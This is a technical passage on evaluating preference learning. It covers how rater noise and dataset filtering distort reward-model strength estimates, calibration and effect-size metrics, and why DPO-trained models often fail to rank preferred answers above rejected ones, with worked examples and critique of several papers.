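If the score gap and the noise scale both double, the probability stays the same. A 60% share for the direct painkiller answer implies a ratio of 0.4, which could come from a gap of 0.4 with a noise scale of 1 or a gap of 4 with a noise scale of 10. In the first case, the answers are nearly equal. In the second, the direct answer is far better, but the prompt is so confusing that people often choose the worse one. More votes would make the estimate of the ratio more precise but wouldn't distinguish these cases.

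The ordinary Bradley-Terry model sets $q(x) = 1$ for every prompt, so disagreement always implies a small gap. If people found Whitfill and Slocum's medical correction harder to judge than the spelling correction, the medical correction could therefore look no more important.

Graded labels could help if each grade stood for a known gap in reward. Khorasani and colleagues study a model in which a comparison produces the score $(\text{gap} - \text{margin})/q$, where the margin is the known amount that the grade represents. One comparison isn't enough to find both the gap and $q$, but two comparisons of the same answers, with margins of 1 and 2, would reveal $q$ because their scores differ by $1/q$. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data have comparisons that would permit this, and even for those prompts, raters supply only choices and grades, not scores. Khorasani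 and colleagues therefore estimate a noise scale by pooling data across prompts, and they acknowledge that it may reflect the model's errors as well as human uncertainty.

### Does a strong grade predict another rater's vote?

Khorasani and colleagues also audited HelpSteer3 to test whether stronger grades accompany wider agreement among raters. For each pair of answers with at least three judgments, they withheld each rater's judgment in turn. If the remaining raters all preferred the same answer, the researchers averaged those raters' grades and checked whether the withheld judgment favoured that answer too.

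They set aside part of the data for the main test, which gave 7,165 withheld votes on 2,467 pairs:

| Average grade from the remaining raters | Withheld votes | Withheld rater agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the top group than in the bottom one (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3). The difference was similar in the larger training portion, at 4.2 points.

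The way Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia cleaned the dataset would by itself make strong grades appear to predict agreement perfectly. They kept the three closest judgments of each pair, and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. Since the scale has no zero, two raters who prefer opposite answers can be within two points only if one chose −1 and the other chose 1. The only disagreements left are therefore those where one rater slightly prefers one answer and two slightly prefer the other. When the dissenter is the withheld rater, the average grade of the other two is exactly 1, so the disagreement is always in the bottom group.

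The counts fit this explanation exactly. The bottom group contains 118 disagreements. A unanimous pair contributes three withheld votes. A pair with one dissenter contributes only one, because the remaining raters agree only when the dissenter is left out. So 118 pairs with a dissenter and 2,349 unanimous pairs would give 7,165 votes, the number in the audit.

Khorasani and colleagues point out that the audit's 100% rates apply only when the remaining raters agree, and that the result doesn't show that the grades are evenly spaced or work as probabilities of agreement. It also can't distinguish a large gap from low noise. The filtering is a more serious problem, because the top groups would have reached 100% even if raters had picked their grades at random.

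A proper test needs the unfiltered judgments, and there are signs that strong grades would do much worse on them. In the unfiltered votes that Zhang and colleagues obtained, at least one rater significantly preferred one answer and at least one significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Filtering also raises the agreement figures reported for datasets. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, is 0.89 for HelpSteer3. Zhang and colleagues kept all the judgments and found only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Some of the difference comes from leaving out the raters who disagreed, though HelpSteer3's raters may also have been better qualified.

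### Accuracy can hide a loss of strength

Reward models are usually tested on reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) gave an early demonstration of how much this measure can miss. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of training pairs from four public datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5.

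A short calculation explains why. If a fraction $p$ of the labels is flipped at random, a rater share of $\alpha$ becomes

$$\alpha' = (1-p)\,\alpha + p\,(1-\alpha)$$

If each label is flipped with probability $p = 0.3$, a preference share of 90% falls to 66% and a share of 60% falls to 54%. Both remain above half, so a model that learned the noisy shares perfectly would still rank every pair correctly. But the Bradley-Terry score differences, which measure preference strength, would shrink by more than half, from about 2.2 to 0.66 and from about 0.4 to 0.16.

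The percentages in the experiment can be high even when a model has kept little of the order, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's peak accuracy was 70%, a coin flip would keep 71% of it. Keeping 78.9% would mean an accuracy of only 55%, and keeping 95.4% would mean 67%. So some of the models may have lost much of the order too. The lowest figure was for Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset.

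Shen and colleagues proposed two further ways to compare datasets. One is how much accuracy improves as the dataset grows. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, more data often didn't help, and training on 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset could give higher accuracy than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's. The other is how similar the two answers in each pair are, measured by comparing numerical representations of them. Training on less similar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones. Similarity is a poor substitute for strength, since two answers can be almost identical and one still be much worse because it gives a dangerous dose.

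### Are the predicted probabilities right?

Calibration measures whether the probabilities that a model's reward margins imply match what people choose. If a model is well calibrated, people choose an answer about 70% of the time when it predicts 70%. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,c_b - \bar p_b\,\big|$$

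Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number, $\bar p_b$ is the average predicted probability that the first answer wins, and $c_b$ is the fraction of cases in which it does. If the preferred answer always came first, $c_b$ would be 1 in every bin and the comparison would be useless. Shen and colleagues therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order.

On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the training labels reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the original model was overconfident and the noise pulled its predictions towards 0.5. Calibration error should accompany accuracy rather than replace it, because a model that has learned nothing and predicts 50% for every pair has a calibration error of zero with this method.

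A test set must contain individual votes before predicted probabilities can be checked against rater shares. Suppose raters split 6–4 on every pair, and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice. A model that correctly predicts 60% for the majority's answer would then have a calibration error of 0.4, because that answer is labelled as preferred in every pair.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that separates strength from order, the Pearson distance correlation. If $r$ is the true score and $s$ is the model's estimate, it is

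$$\mathrm{PDC} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)|,\; |s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)|\big)$$

The value is 1 if the sizes of the estimated gaps rise in exact proportion to the true ones, and 0 if the model has learned nothing about them. Unlike calibration error, it doesn't change if someone multiplies all the model's scores by ten. It ignores direction, so a model that reversed every preference could still score 1. The bigger practical problem is that it requires the true scores, which researchers know only in simulations, though Kaufmann and colleagues suggest an approximation for real data.

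### The paired effect size

Another measure, the paired effect size, divides the average margin by its standard deviation across pairs:

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The effect size has no units, so it can be used to compare reward models that score on different scales. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report it in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They trained a model to write marking criteria for research reports, and another model scored pairs of reports against those criteria. Their most accurate version gave the preferred report the higher score in 65.7% of pairs, with an effect size of 0.376. A version trained only on human preferences, without extra rewards for format and quality, had a lower accuracy of 64.8% but a larger effect size of 0.384.

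The effect size often adds little information beyond accuracy. If the margins follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.376 implies an accuracy of about 65%, close to what Lv and colleagues observed. The effect size is more informative when the accuracy it implies differs from the observed accuracy. Criteria that people had written for reports in general reached only 48.8% accuracy, but their effect size of 0.192 would normally imply about 58%. Either the correct margins were larger than the incorrect ones, or ties, which count as errors, lowered the accuracy.

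A high effect size also doesn't mean that a model's margins match the strength of human preferences. Suppose the true margin is 0.4 for half the pairs and 2.2 for the other half. A model that reproduces these margins exactly has an effect size of about 1.4, while one that assigns 1.3 to every pair has an infinite effect size because its margins don't vary. The second model's margins don't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

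### When both answers are bad

The gap between two answers doesn't show whether either of them is good. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) calls this missing information "baseline desirability". In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10, a pair rated 9 and 8 has the same gap as a pair rated 3 and 2. *DPL* treats answers rated 7 or higher as acceptable and those below 4 as unacceptable, so it would accept both answers in the first pair and reject both in the second. About 17% of UltraFeedback pairs have roughly equal ratings, so their gap is near zero whether the answers are excellent or terrible.

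HelpSteer3's raters could mark a pair as having no valid answer, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair marked this way. Most preference datasets don't include this option. If both painkiller answers gave the wrong maximum dose, raters might still strongly prefer the clearer one, and DPO would learn from that pair as it would from a pair of good answers.

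## Do trained models rank the preferred answer higher?

In a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Chen and colleagues found that preference optimisation often fails to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one, the minimum one would expect of it. On most of the datasets they tried, well-known open models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

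### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Their measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one:

$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For a model trained with DPO, reward accuracy instead compares the two answers' implicit rewards, so it doesn't account for which answer ranked higher before training.

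To see how the measures can disagree, suppose the reference model favours the cautious answer to the painkiller question, although six of the ten raters prefer the direct one. DPO then changes the log-probabilities like this:

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer (preferred) | −45 | −43 |
| Cautious answer (rejected) | −40 | −42 |

The direct answer has gained 4 nats (units of natural logarithm) relative to the cautious one, a factor of about 55. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward margin is 0.4, so reward accuracy counts the pair as correct. But the cautious answer is still 1 nat ahead, or 2.7 times as likely, so ranking accuracy counts the pair as wrong. A margin of 0.4 is almost exactly what the Bradley-Terry model implies for a 6–4 split, so the model has learned the strength of the preference even though it still ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

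Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because a model samples its answers from $\pi_\theta$, not from the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The difference is even clearer in RLHF, where reward accuracy measures the separate reward model rather than the language model that people use. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, since a model could rank every pair correctly and still write poor text.

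Length complicates the measure, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. At an average probability of 0.5 per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −69 and one of 200 tokens has −139. Raters tend to prefer the longer answer, which lowers ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a length-normalised version, which compares the (geometric) average probability per token. However, nobody knows how to make a model write answers with probability proportional to that average, so a good normalised score may have little to do with what the model writes.

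### Scores close to chance

The study covers more than a dozen open models, all in the 7-billion-parameter class or smaller, with samples of 1,000 examples per dataset. Four of the models had been through preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO. Their scores were:

| Dataset | Chance | Raw ranking accuracy | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, test split | 50% | 46–47% | 51–53% |
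| Stanford Human Preferences, test split | 50% | 23–24% | 42–45% |
| AlpacaFarm, without ties | 50% | 39–42% | 53–56% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 50% | 75–80% | 57–95% |
| Stack Exchange Preferences | Depends on the number of answers | 13–22% | 32–33% |
| UltraFeedback | 4.2% | 1.2–1.8% | 2.5–3.5% |

UltraFeedback's very low scores should be judged by a different standard, because each prompt has four answers and Chen and colleagues counted an example as correct only if the model put all four in exactly the right order. There are 24 possible orders, so guessing succeeds about 4.2% of the time, and a model can get five of the six pairs right and still fail. The scores are still a little below chance, perhaps because GPT-4 sometimes gave two of the four answers the same rating, which no strict order can match.

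Synthetic Instruct is the only dataset with high scores, but those scores are weak evidence of the effect of preference training. GPT-2, a small 2019 model with no preference training, reaches 81.5% on it after length normalisation. The preferred answers in that dataset are apparently just easier for a language model to predict.

On Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of Reddit comments, raw accuracy is only about 24%, well below chance. Length is the likely reason, since normalising for it raises accuracy by about 20 points. The choice of examples also matters. On the dataset's training split, the four models reach 57 to 60% after normalisation. Memorisation can't explain this, because GPT-2, which is older than the dataset, improves just as much, from 41% to 57%.

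DPO made little difference to how often Zephyr and Tulu 2 ranked the preferred answer higher. On HH-RLHF, Zephyr's raw accuracy went from 46.2% before DPO to 46.5% after, and Tulu 2's went from 46.7% to 46.1%. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr's went from 41.5% to 42.1% and Tulu 2's from 41.9% to 42.1%. A sample of 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these changes are indistinguishable from zero. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers didn't help much either, as expected, because it gives the model no information about which of two answers is better.

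DPO may still have changed what the models write, because ranking accuracy compares two exact strings, and a model will almost never produce either of them word for word. Suppose a model makes the dataset's direct painkiller answer 100 times as likely as the cautious one, but could phrase the direct answer in only ten equally likely ways and the cautious one in 10,000. It would then give cautious advice ten times as often as direct advice, despite ranking the direct answer higher. A model can also rank the cautious answer higher and still give direct advice more often. A low score shows that the model has not learned the order of the recorded answers, but it does not show that the model behaves against the raters' wishes.

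### What perfect training would achieve

Even perfect training would not rank every pair correctly, because DPO and RLHF also hold the model close to its reference model. Chen and colleagues worked out how far this limits the ranking. They start from the optimal model in the derivation of DPO, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. For two answers to the same prompt, the normalising term cancels:

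$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward difference is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the true share of raters who prefer $y_w$. Substituting it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

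The ideal model ranks a pair correctly when the right-hand side is greater than 1. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds, and the alignment gap is the idealised ranking accuracy minus the real model's ranking accuracy.

The formula is easier to use in logarithms. Let $c = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ be the difference, in nats, between the reference model's log-probabilities for the rejected and preferred answers. Perfect training raises the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, and the trained model ranks the preferred answer higher only if this gain exceeds $c$.

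In the painkiller example, $c = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If 60% of raters prefer the direct answer, the gain is $0.405/0.1 = 4.05$ nats. That is less than 5, so even the ideal model leaves the cautious answer 0.95 nats ahead, or 2.6 times as likely. If 70% of raters preferred the direct answer, the gain would be 8.47 nats and the direct answer would be about 32 times as likely as the cautious one. The order flips when the share of raters who prefer the direct answer passes $\sigma(\beta c)$, here 62%.

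### The size of the alignment gap

The formula requires rater shares, so Chen and colleagues used the AlpacaFarm pairs, each of which four people had judged. They didn't know every model's $\beta$, so they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, and reported the lowest, median and highest idealised accuracy. The gaps below use the median and are in percentage points.

| Model | Raw | Idealised raw | Gap | Normalised | Idealised normalised | Gap |
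|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 57 | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% | 44 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 57 | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 44 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 53 | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% | 19 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 59 | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 44 |

The idealised figures are probably too high, which would make the gaps of 19 to 59 points too large as well. One reason is that four raters can't record a narrow majority. Leaving out ties, every pair splits 3–1 or 4–0, so the smallest majority share that can enter the formula is 75%. If the true share is 60%, four random raters tie 35% of the time. When they don't tie, they favour the less popular answer 27% of the time, and the formula then treats that answer as the one to rank first.

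Unanimous votes cause a bigger distortion. A share of 100% would make the gain infinite, so Chen and colleagues added 0.001 to the losing side's share. The size of the gain then depends mostly on this arbitrary constant. A more standard way to estimate a share from a few votes is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which turns 4–0 into 5–1. The table compares the resulting gains, in nats:

| Vote | Treatment | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ |
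|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | Add 0.001 to the losing share | 69 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 4–0 | Add one vote to each side | 16 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 3–1 | Use the vote as it is | 11 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 3–1 | Add one vote to each side | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the small constant gives a unanimous vote a gain of 69 nats, which is enough to reverse almost any ranking. If 80% of the population preferred an answer, the correct gain would be only 14 nats, but four raters would still choose it unanimously 41% of the time.

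The small number of raters and the constant don't fully explain the raw figures, though. A larger $\beta$ means a smaller gain, so the lowest idealised accuracy must belong to $\beta = 10$, where no vote raises the preferred answer's relative likelihood by more than a factor of two (0.69 nats). Before DPO, Zephyr ranked 41.5% of these pairs correctly. For the idealised figure to be 90%, it must have given the rejected answer a higher probability, but at most twice as high, in almost half of all pairs. That is hard to believe of whole answers, because a difference in length of 20 tokens, at a probability of 0.5 each, already changes the probability by a factor of a million.

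The normalised figures have a different problem, because they are the ideal for a length-normalised objective rather than for the DPO objective that Chen and colleagues analyse. The formula's gain applies to the log-probability of a whole answer, so for answers of 200 tokens, a gain of 11 nats raises the average by only 0.055 nats per token. But they put length-normalised probabilities into the formula, which adds all 11 nats to the average.

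A rough alternative is to assume that raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, which corresponds to the 73% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors. Perfect training at $\beta = 0.1$ would then correct a pair only if $c$ were below 16.6 nats. About 24 extra tokens in the preferred answer add that much to $c$, so many pairs with a longer preferred answer would stay in the wrong order. The ideal accuracy would still be well above the reference model's if $c$ were below 16.6 nats for a good share of the pairs that the reference model misranks. There is therefore probably a real gap, but the AlpacaFarm figures don't establish its size.

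The formula describes a model trained perfectly on these pairs, but the four models were trained on other data, much of it undocumented. Part of the gap may therefore come from preferences that didn't carry over to new prompts, or from raters with different tastes. Finding out whether the training itself is at fault requires testing each model on pairs it was trained on.

### Why wrong orders persist

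For that test, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model. They tracked which of 1,000 training pairs each model ranked correctly at each stage. For Pythia 2.8B, the loss kept falling and the implicit reward margins kept rising. But by the point of lowest validation loss, when developers would normally stop training, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Most of the increase in margins was on pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

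Some of those pairs may be mislabelled, in which case their ranking should not change. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues averaged the scores of ten reward models trained on the same dataset, the rejected answer scored higher in about a quarter of the pairs. But label errors on that scale could not explain why more than nine in ten misranked pairs stayed misranked.

The explanation follows from the loss. At the start of training, the trained model equals the reference model, so every implicit reward margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, whether or not its order is correct. For a misranked pair to reach a tie, the preferred answer must gain $c$ nats, which makes the implicit reward margin $\beta c$. The order is therefore correct exactly when the loss on the pair is at or below

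$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, this flipping threshold falls quickly as the reference model's error grows:

| $c$ (nats) | Rejected answer's initial advantage | Loss needed to flip | Rater share at which the ideal model flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.474 | 62.2% |
| 20 | 485 million to 1 | 0.127 | 88.1% |
| 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ to 1 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

In the last two columns, the loss needed to flip a pair is minus the logarithm of the rater share. To flip a pair with $c = 50$, the model must predict that at least 99.3% of people prefer the answer labelled $y_w$.

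A loss of 0.5 would look like decent progress from the starting value of 0.693. At $\beta = 0.1$ it corresponds to a gain of 4.3 nats, so a pair with $c = 5$ would be close to flipping and a pair with $c = 20$ would still be far from it. One can't infer ranking accuracy from a DPO loss curve, because the loss depends only on the gain and is therefore the same for both pairs and for a pair that was ranked correctly from the beginning.

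Training also has a weaker effect on a pair as it approaches the tie. The DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is its implicit reward margin. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair. When a pair with $c = 5$ reaches a tie, its weight is still sizeable at 0.38. For $c = 20$ it is 0.12, and for $c = 50$ it is 0.007, so the pair has almost stopped contributing to the gradient before its order changes. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss after a single pass through the data, which leaves little time for slow progress.

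The pairs with the largest $c$ had much longer answers than the easy ones, as one would expect if $c$ adds up over tokens. The easy pairs also tended to have less ambiguous labels.

A similar limit applies to identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. IPO trains the model to raise the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's by a fixed amount, $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ nats, which is 5 nats when $\beta = 0.1$. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than this amount, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the rejected answer higher.

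### Do DPO and RLHF still have the same goal?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace the problem to the claim that made DPO attractive, namely that it optimises the same objective as RLHF. They argue that this is true only if every pair in the dataset satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\,\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

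The left side is $-c$, and under the Bradley-Terry model the right side is minus the gain from perfect training. The inequality is therefore the same condition as in the previous calculation, that the gain exceeds $c$. For the painkiller pair, it fails at a rater share of 60% and holds at 70%.

Yang and colleagues are right that when the condition fails, the optimal RLHF model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. They are also right that this will happen most with poor reference models, which need preference training most. But Chen and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum for any reference model, as long as the data contains the true rater shares and the model is flexible enough to fit them. At a share of 60%, for example, both methods give the cautious answer a log-probability 0.95 nats higher than the alternative. This makes it harder to accept Yang and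 colleagues' further conclusion that the two methods optimise fundamentally different objectives when the condition fails.

The methods do differ when each pair has a single label. The DPO loss on that label keeps falling as the margin grows without limit, whereas RLHF with a fixed reward model settles at a finite margin. But this difference appears whether or not the condition holds. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that RLHF itself favours the rejected answer in these cases, which they regard as the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. Wanting the raters' order in every case is therefore a reason to object to the goal that both methods share, and not only to DPO.

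Their analysis is more convincing as a description of how training can go wrong partway through. They define an undesirable region in which the preference margin (the trained model's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one) is negative but higher than the reference model's. A model in this region has a lower loss than at the start but still ranks the pair incorrectly. For the painkiller pair, the region runs from −5 to 0. If the rater share is 60%, the ideal margin is −0.95, so even perfect training ends inside the region. If the share is 70%, the ideal margin is 3.47, and the model remains in the region only if training stops early or the gradient becomes too weak. Either situation could explain the low flip rate on HH-RLHF, because the rater share can't be determined from one label per pair.

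Yang and colleagues also compare DPO with older ranking methods, which penalise a model until the preferred item leads by some target margin. As $\beta$ becomes very large, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches

$$\max\big(0,\; -c - \delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the preference margin. The target is then $-c$, so if the reference model favours the rejected answer by 5 nats, the penalty disappears once the trained model favours it by slightly less. At ordinary values of $\beta$ the penalty fades gradually instead. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 5$, the loss is still 0.474 at a tie and continues to push the margin up. The comparison gives a good intuition for the problem but exaggerates it for the settings that people use.

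### Does a lower loss guarantee a better ranking?

Developers cannot train a network directly on the number of misranked pairs, because a small change to the network usually leaves that number the same. Instead, they minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and hope that the errors fall with it. A surrogate is consistent if pushing it towards its minimum also pushes the ranking error towards its minimum.

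Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that the standard losses, including DPO's, carry no useful guarantee of this kind for neural networks. Their proof allows the answers to be ranked by any score, including the implicit reward. For DPO, the result is therefore about reward accuracy and is separate from the objection about reference models.

The main assumption is that some pairs of answers are so alike that every network in the family gives them nearly the same score. In a dataset with just one such pair, whose scores can differ by at most 0.01, a network that scores the two answers equally has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best possible network has a loss of 0.688. The first network is within 0.005 of the minimum, but its ranking error is 100% because Mohri and Zhong count the tie as an error. As the answers become more alike, the difference in loss approaches zero while the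 ranking error stays at 100%.

This is a worst case, built from near-synonyms that few people would mind a model confusing. It doesn't explain why a model ranks a clearly worse answer above a better one. Mohri and Zhong also prove that, for a finite dataset, driving the DPO loss to zero removes every ranking error if no labels contradict each other and the network can separate all the pairs and enlarge the differences between its scores without limit. A zero loss would also meet every flipping threshold, so the raw order would be correct too. Real datasets violate the first condition whenever raters disagree, and developers usually use validation loss to decide when to stop, which is well before the training loss reaches zero.

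A more favourable result comes from Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They study what they call contextual preference accuracy, which is reward accuracy measured against the choices of the whole population of raters. If $A$ is this accuracy and $L$ is the logistic loss, then

$$A^* - A \le \sqrt{2\,(L - L^*)}$$

where $A^*$ is the highest accuracy and $L^*$ the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. A loss within 0.005 of $L^*$ guarantees an accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best possible.

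The two results are compatible because they compare the loss with different minimums. Mohri and Zhong use the lowest loss that any network in the family can reach, while Wills and colleagues use the lowest that any predictor could reach. In the near-synonym example, an unrestricted predictor could bring the loss down to zero, so the network that scores both answers equally is 0.693 above the minimum. At that distance, the inequality allows any accuracy. A low loss is therefore reassuring only if the model family can come close to the true preferences.

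Making the network bigger doesn't always bring it closer to human preferences. Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model by adding the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under that model, each answer has a single score and the sum is zero. For the three raters whose majorities formed a cycle, each term is $\log 2$ and the sum is 2.08. If 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 65% prefer A to C, the sum is 0.63, even though a single order fits all three majorities. Under some extra assumptions, they prove that the average square of this sum sets a lower bound on DPO's excess loss, however large the network. In the second example, the bound limits only how accurately the network can predict the strength of each preference, since scores can still rank all three answers correctly.

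None of this guarantees good ranking accuracy. Wills and colleagues, citing Chen and colleagues, note that training can raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's without making it the more probable of the two. Both answers can even become less probable during training, with the lost probability going to text that no rater has judged.

### Measurements on newer models

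The models that Chen and colleagues tested are old by 2026 standards, and nobody appears to have repeated their measurement of raw ranking accuracy and the alignment gap on open models released in 2025 or 2026. The flipping threshold doesn't depend on a model's size or age, but the typical value of $c$ might. A better reference model would make fewer and smaller errors, and training could correct a larger share of them.

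The closest figures come from Mohri and Zhong, who trained two models from 2024. After DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B had a "ranking accuracy" of 76.6% on test pairs with dissimilar answers, 71.6% on those with similar answers, and 59.0% on the most ambiguous fifth of the pairs. On another dataset, Qwen2.5 7B reached 77.4% on dissimilar pairs and 72.7% on similar ones. These results don't show that newer models have closed the gap, even though they are far above the figures from 2024. They may be reward accuracies, because Mohri and Zhong define ranking error through a score that may be the implicit reward. Their UltraFeedback test is also much easier than putting four answers in the exact order, because it uses pairs.

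*AMaPO* (2025), which introduces a preference optimisation method with an adaptive margin, defines ranking accuracy by the model's own probabilities, but then treats the sign of a training score as equivalent for most DPO-style methods. This is wrong for DPO, because the score subtracts a different reference log-probability from each answer's log-probability. For example, the painkiller pair with log-probabilities of −43 and −42 has a positive score but is in the wrong order. Anyone who computes reward accuracy for a DPO model already has the log-probabilities needed for ranking accuracy, so they could report both without running the model again.

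## Does a better ranking mean better answers?

A model that ranks recorded answers more accurately doesn't always write better ones. When Chen and colleagues tracked a model through DPO training, its ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while it was still close to the reference model. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

### How the two measures can diverge

Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities of two stored answers, which people or other models may have written. Win rate depends on what the model writes itself. In the definition that *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives, the win rate of a model $\pi_\theta$ over a baseline $\pi_b$ is

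$$\mathrm{WR} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\pi_b}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

where $y$ is the model's answer and $y'$ is the baseline's. An answer that the model almost never writes has almost no effect on this average.

Suppose a model has a win rate of 60%, and someone alters it so that it replies "banana" 99% of the time and otherwise answers as before. Every answer in the preference dataset becomes 100 times less likely. The ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers stays the same, and so do the ranking accuracy, the reward accuracy and the DPO loss. But the win rate falls to about 0.6%. RLHF would penalise this model heavily, because its KL penalty covers the answers the model writes, and the reference model hardly ever writes "banana". The DPO loss is computed only on answers in the dataset, so it doesn't penalise the change.

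The win rate can also improve while ranking accuracy stays at zero. In the painkiller example, the reference model gives the cautious answer a log-probability 5 nats higher than the direct one, but six of the ten raters prefer the direct one. Perfect training at $\beta = 0.1$ leaves the cautious answer 2.6 times as likely as the direct one, so the model still ranks the pair incorrectly. If these were the only possible answers, training would raise the probability of the direct answer from 0.7% to 28%. The trained model would then beat the reference model 52.7% of the time, whereas always giving the direct answer would win about 60% of the time.

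Zhang and Ranganath point out that training DPO on the model's own fresh answers would solve only part of this problem. The loss would then cover what the model writes, but it would still measure how well the implicit rewards predict people's choices. A model can get better at predicting those choices without writing answers that win more often.

### Two experiments with Pythia 2.8B

Chen and colleagues compared the two measures on Pythia 2.8B, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. At several checkpoints during one pass of DPO training, they measured ranking accuracy and had GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's answers against the reference model's. The win rate began to fall while the loss was still falling on both training and test data, so a developer who watched only the test loss would have kept training.

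For the other experiment, they changed how much the reference model matters by adding a factor $\gamma$ to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\delta + \gamma c)\big)\big]$$

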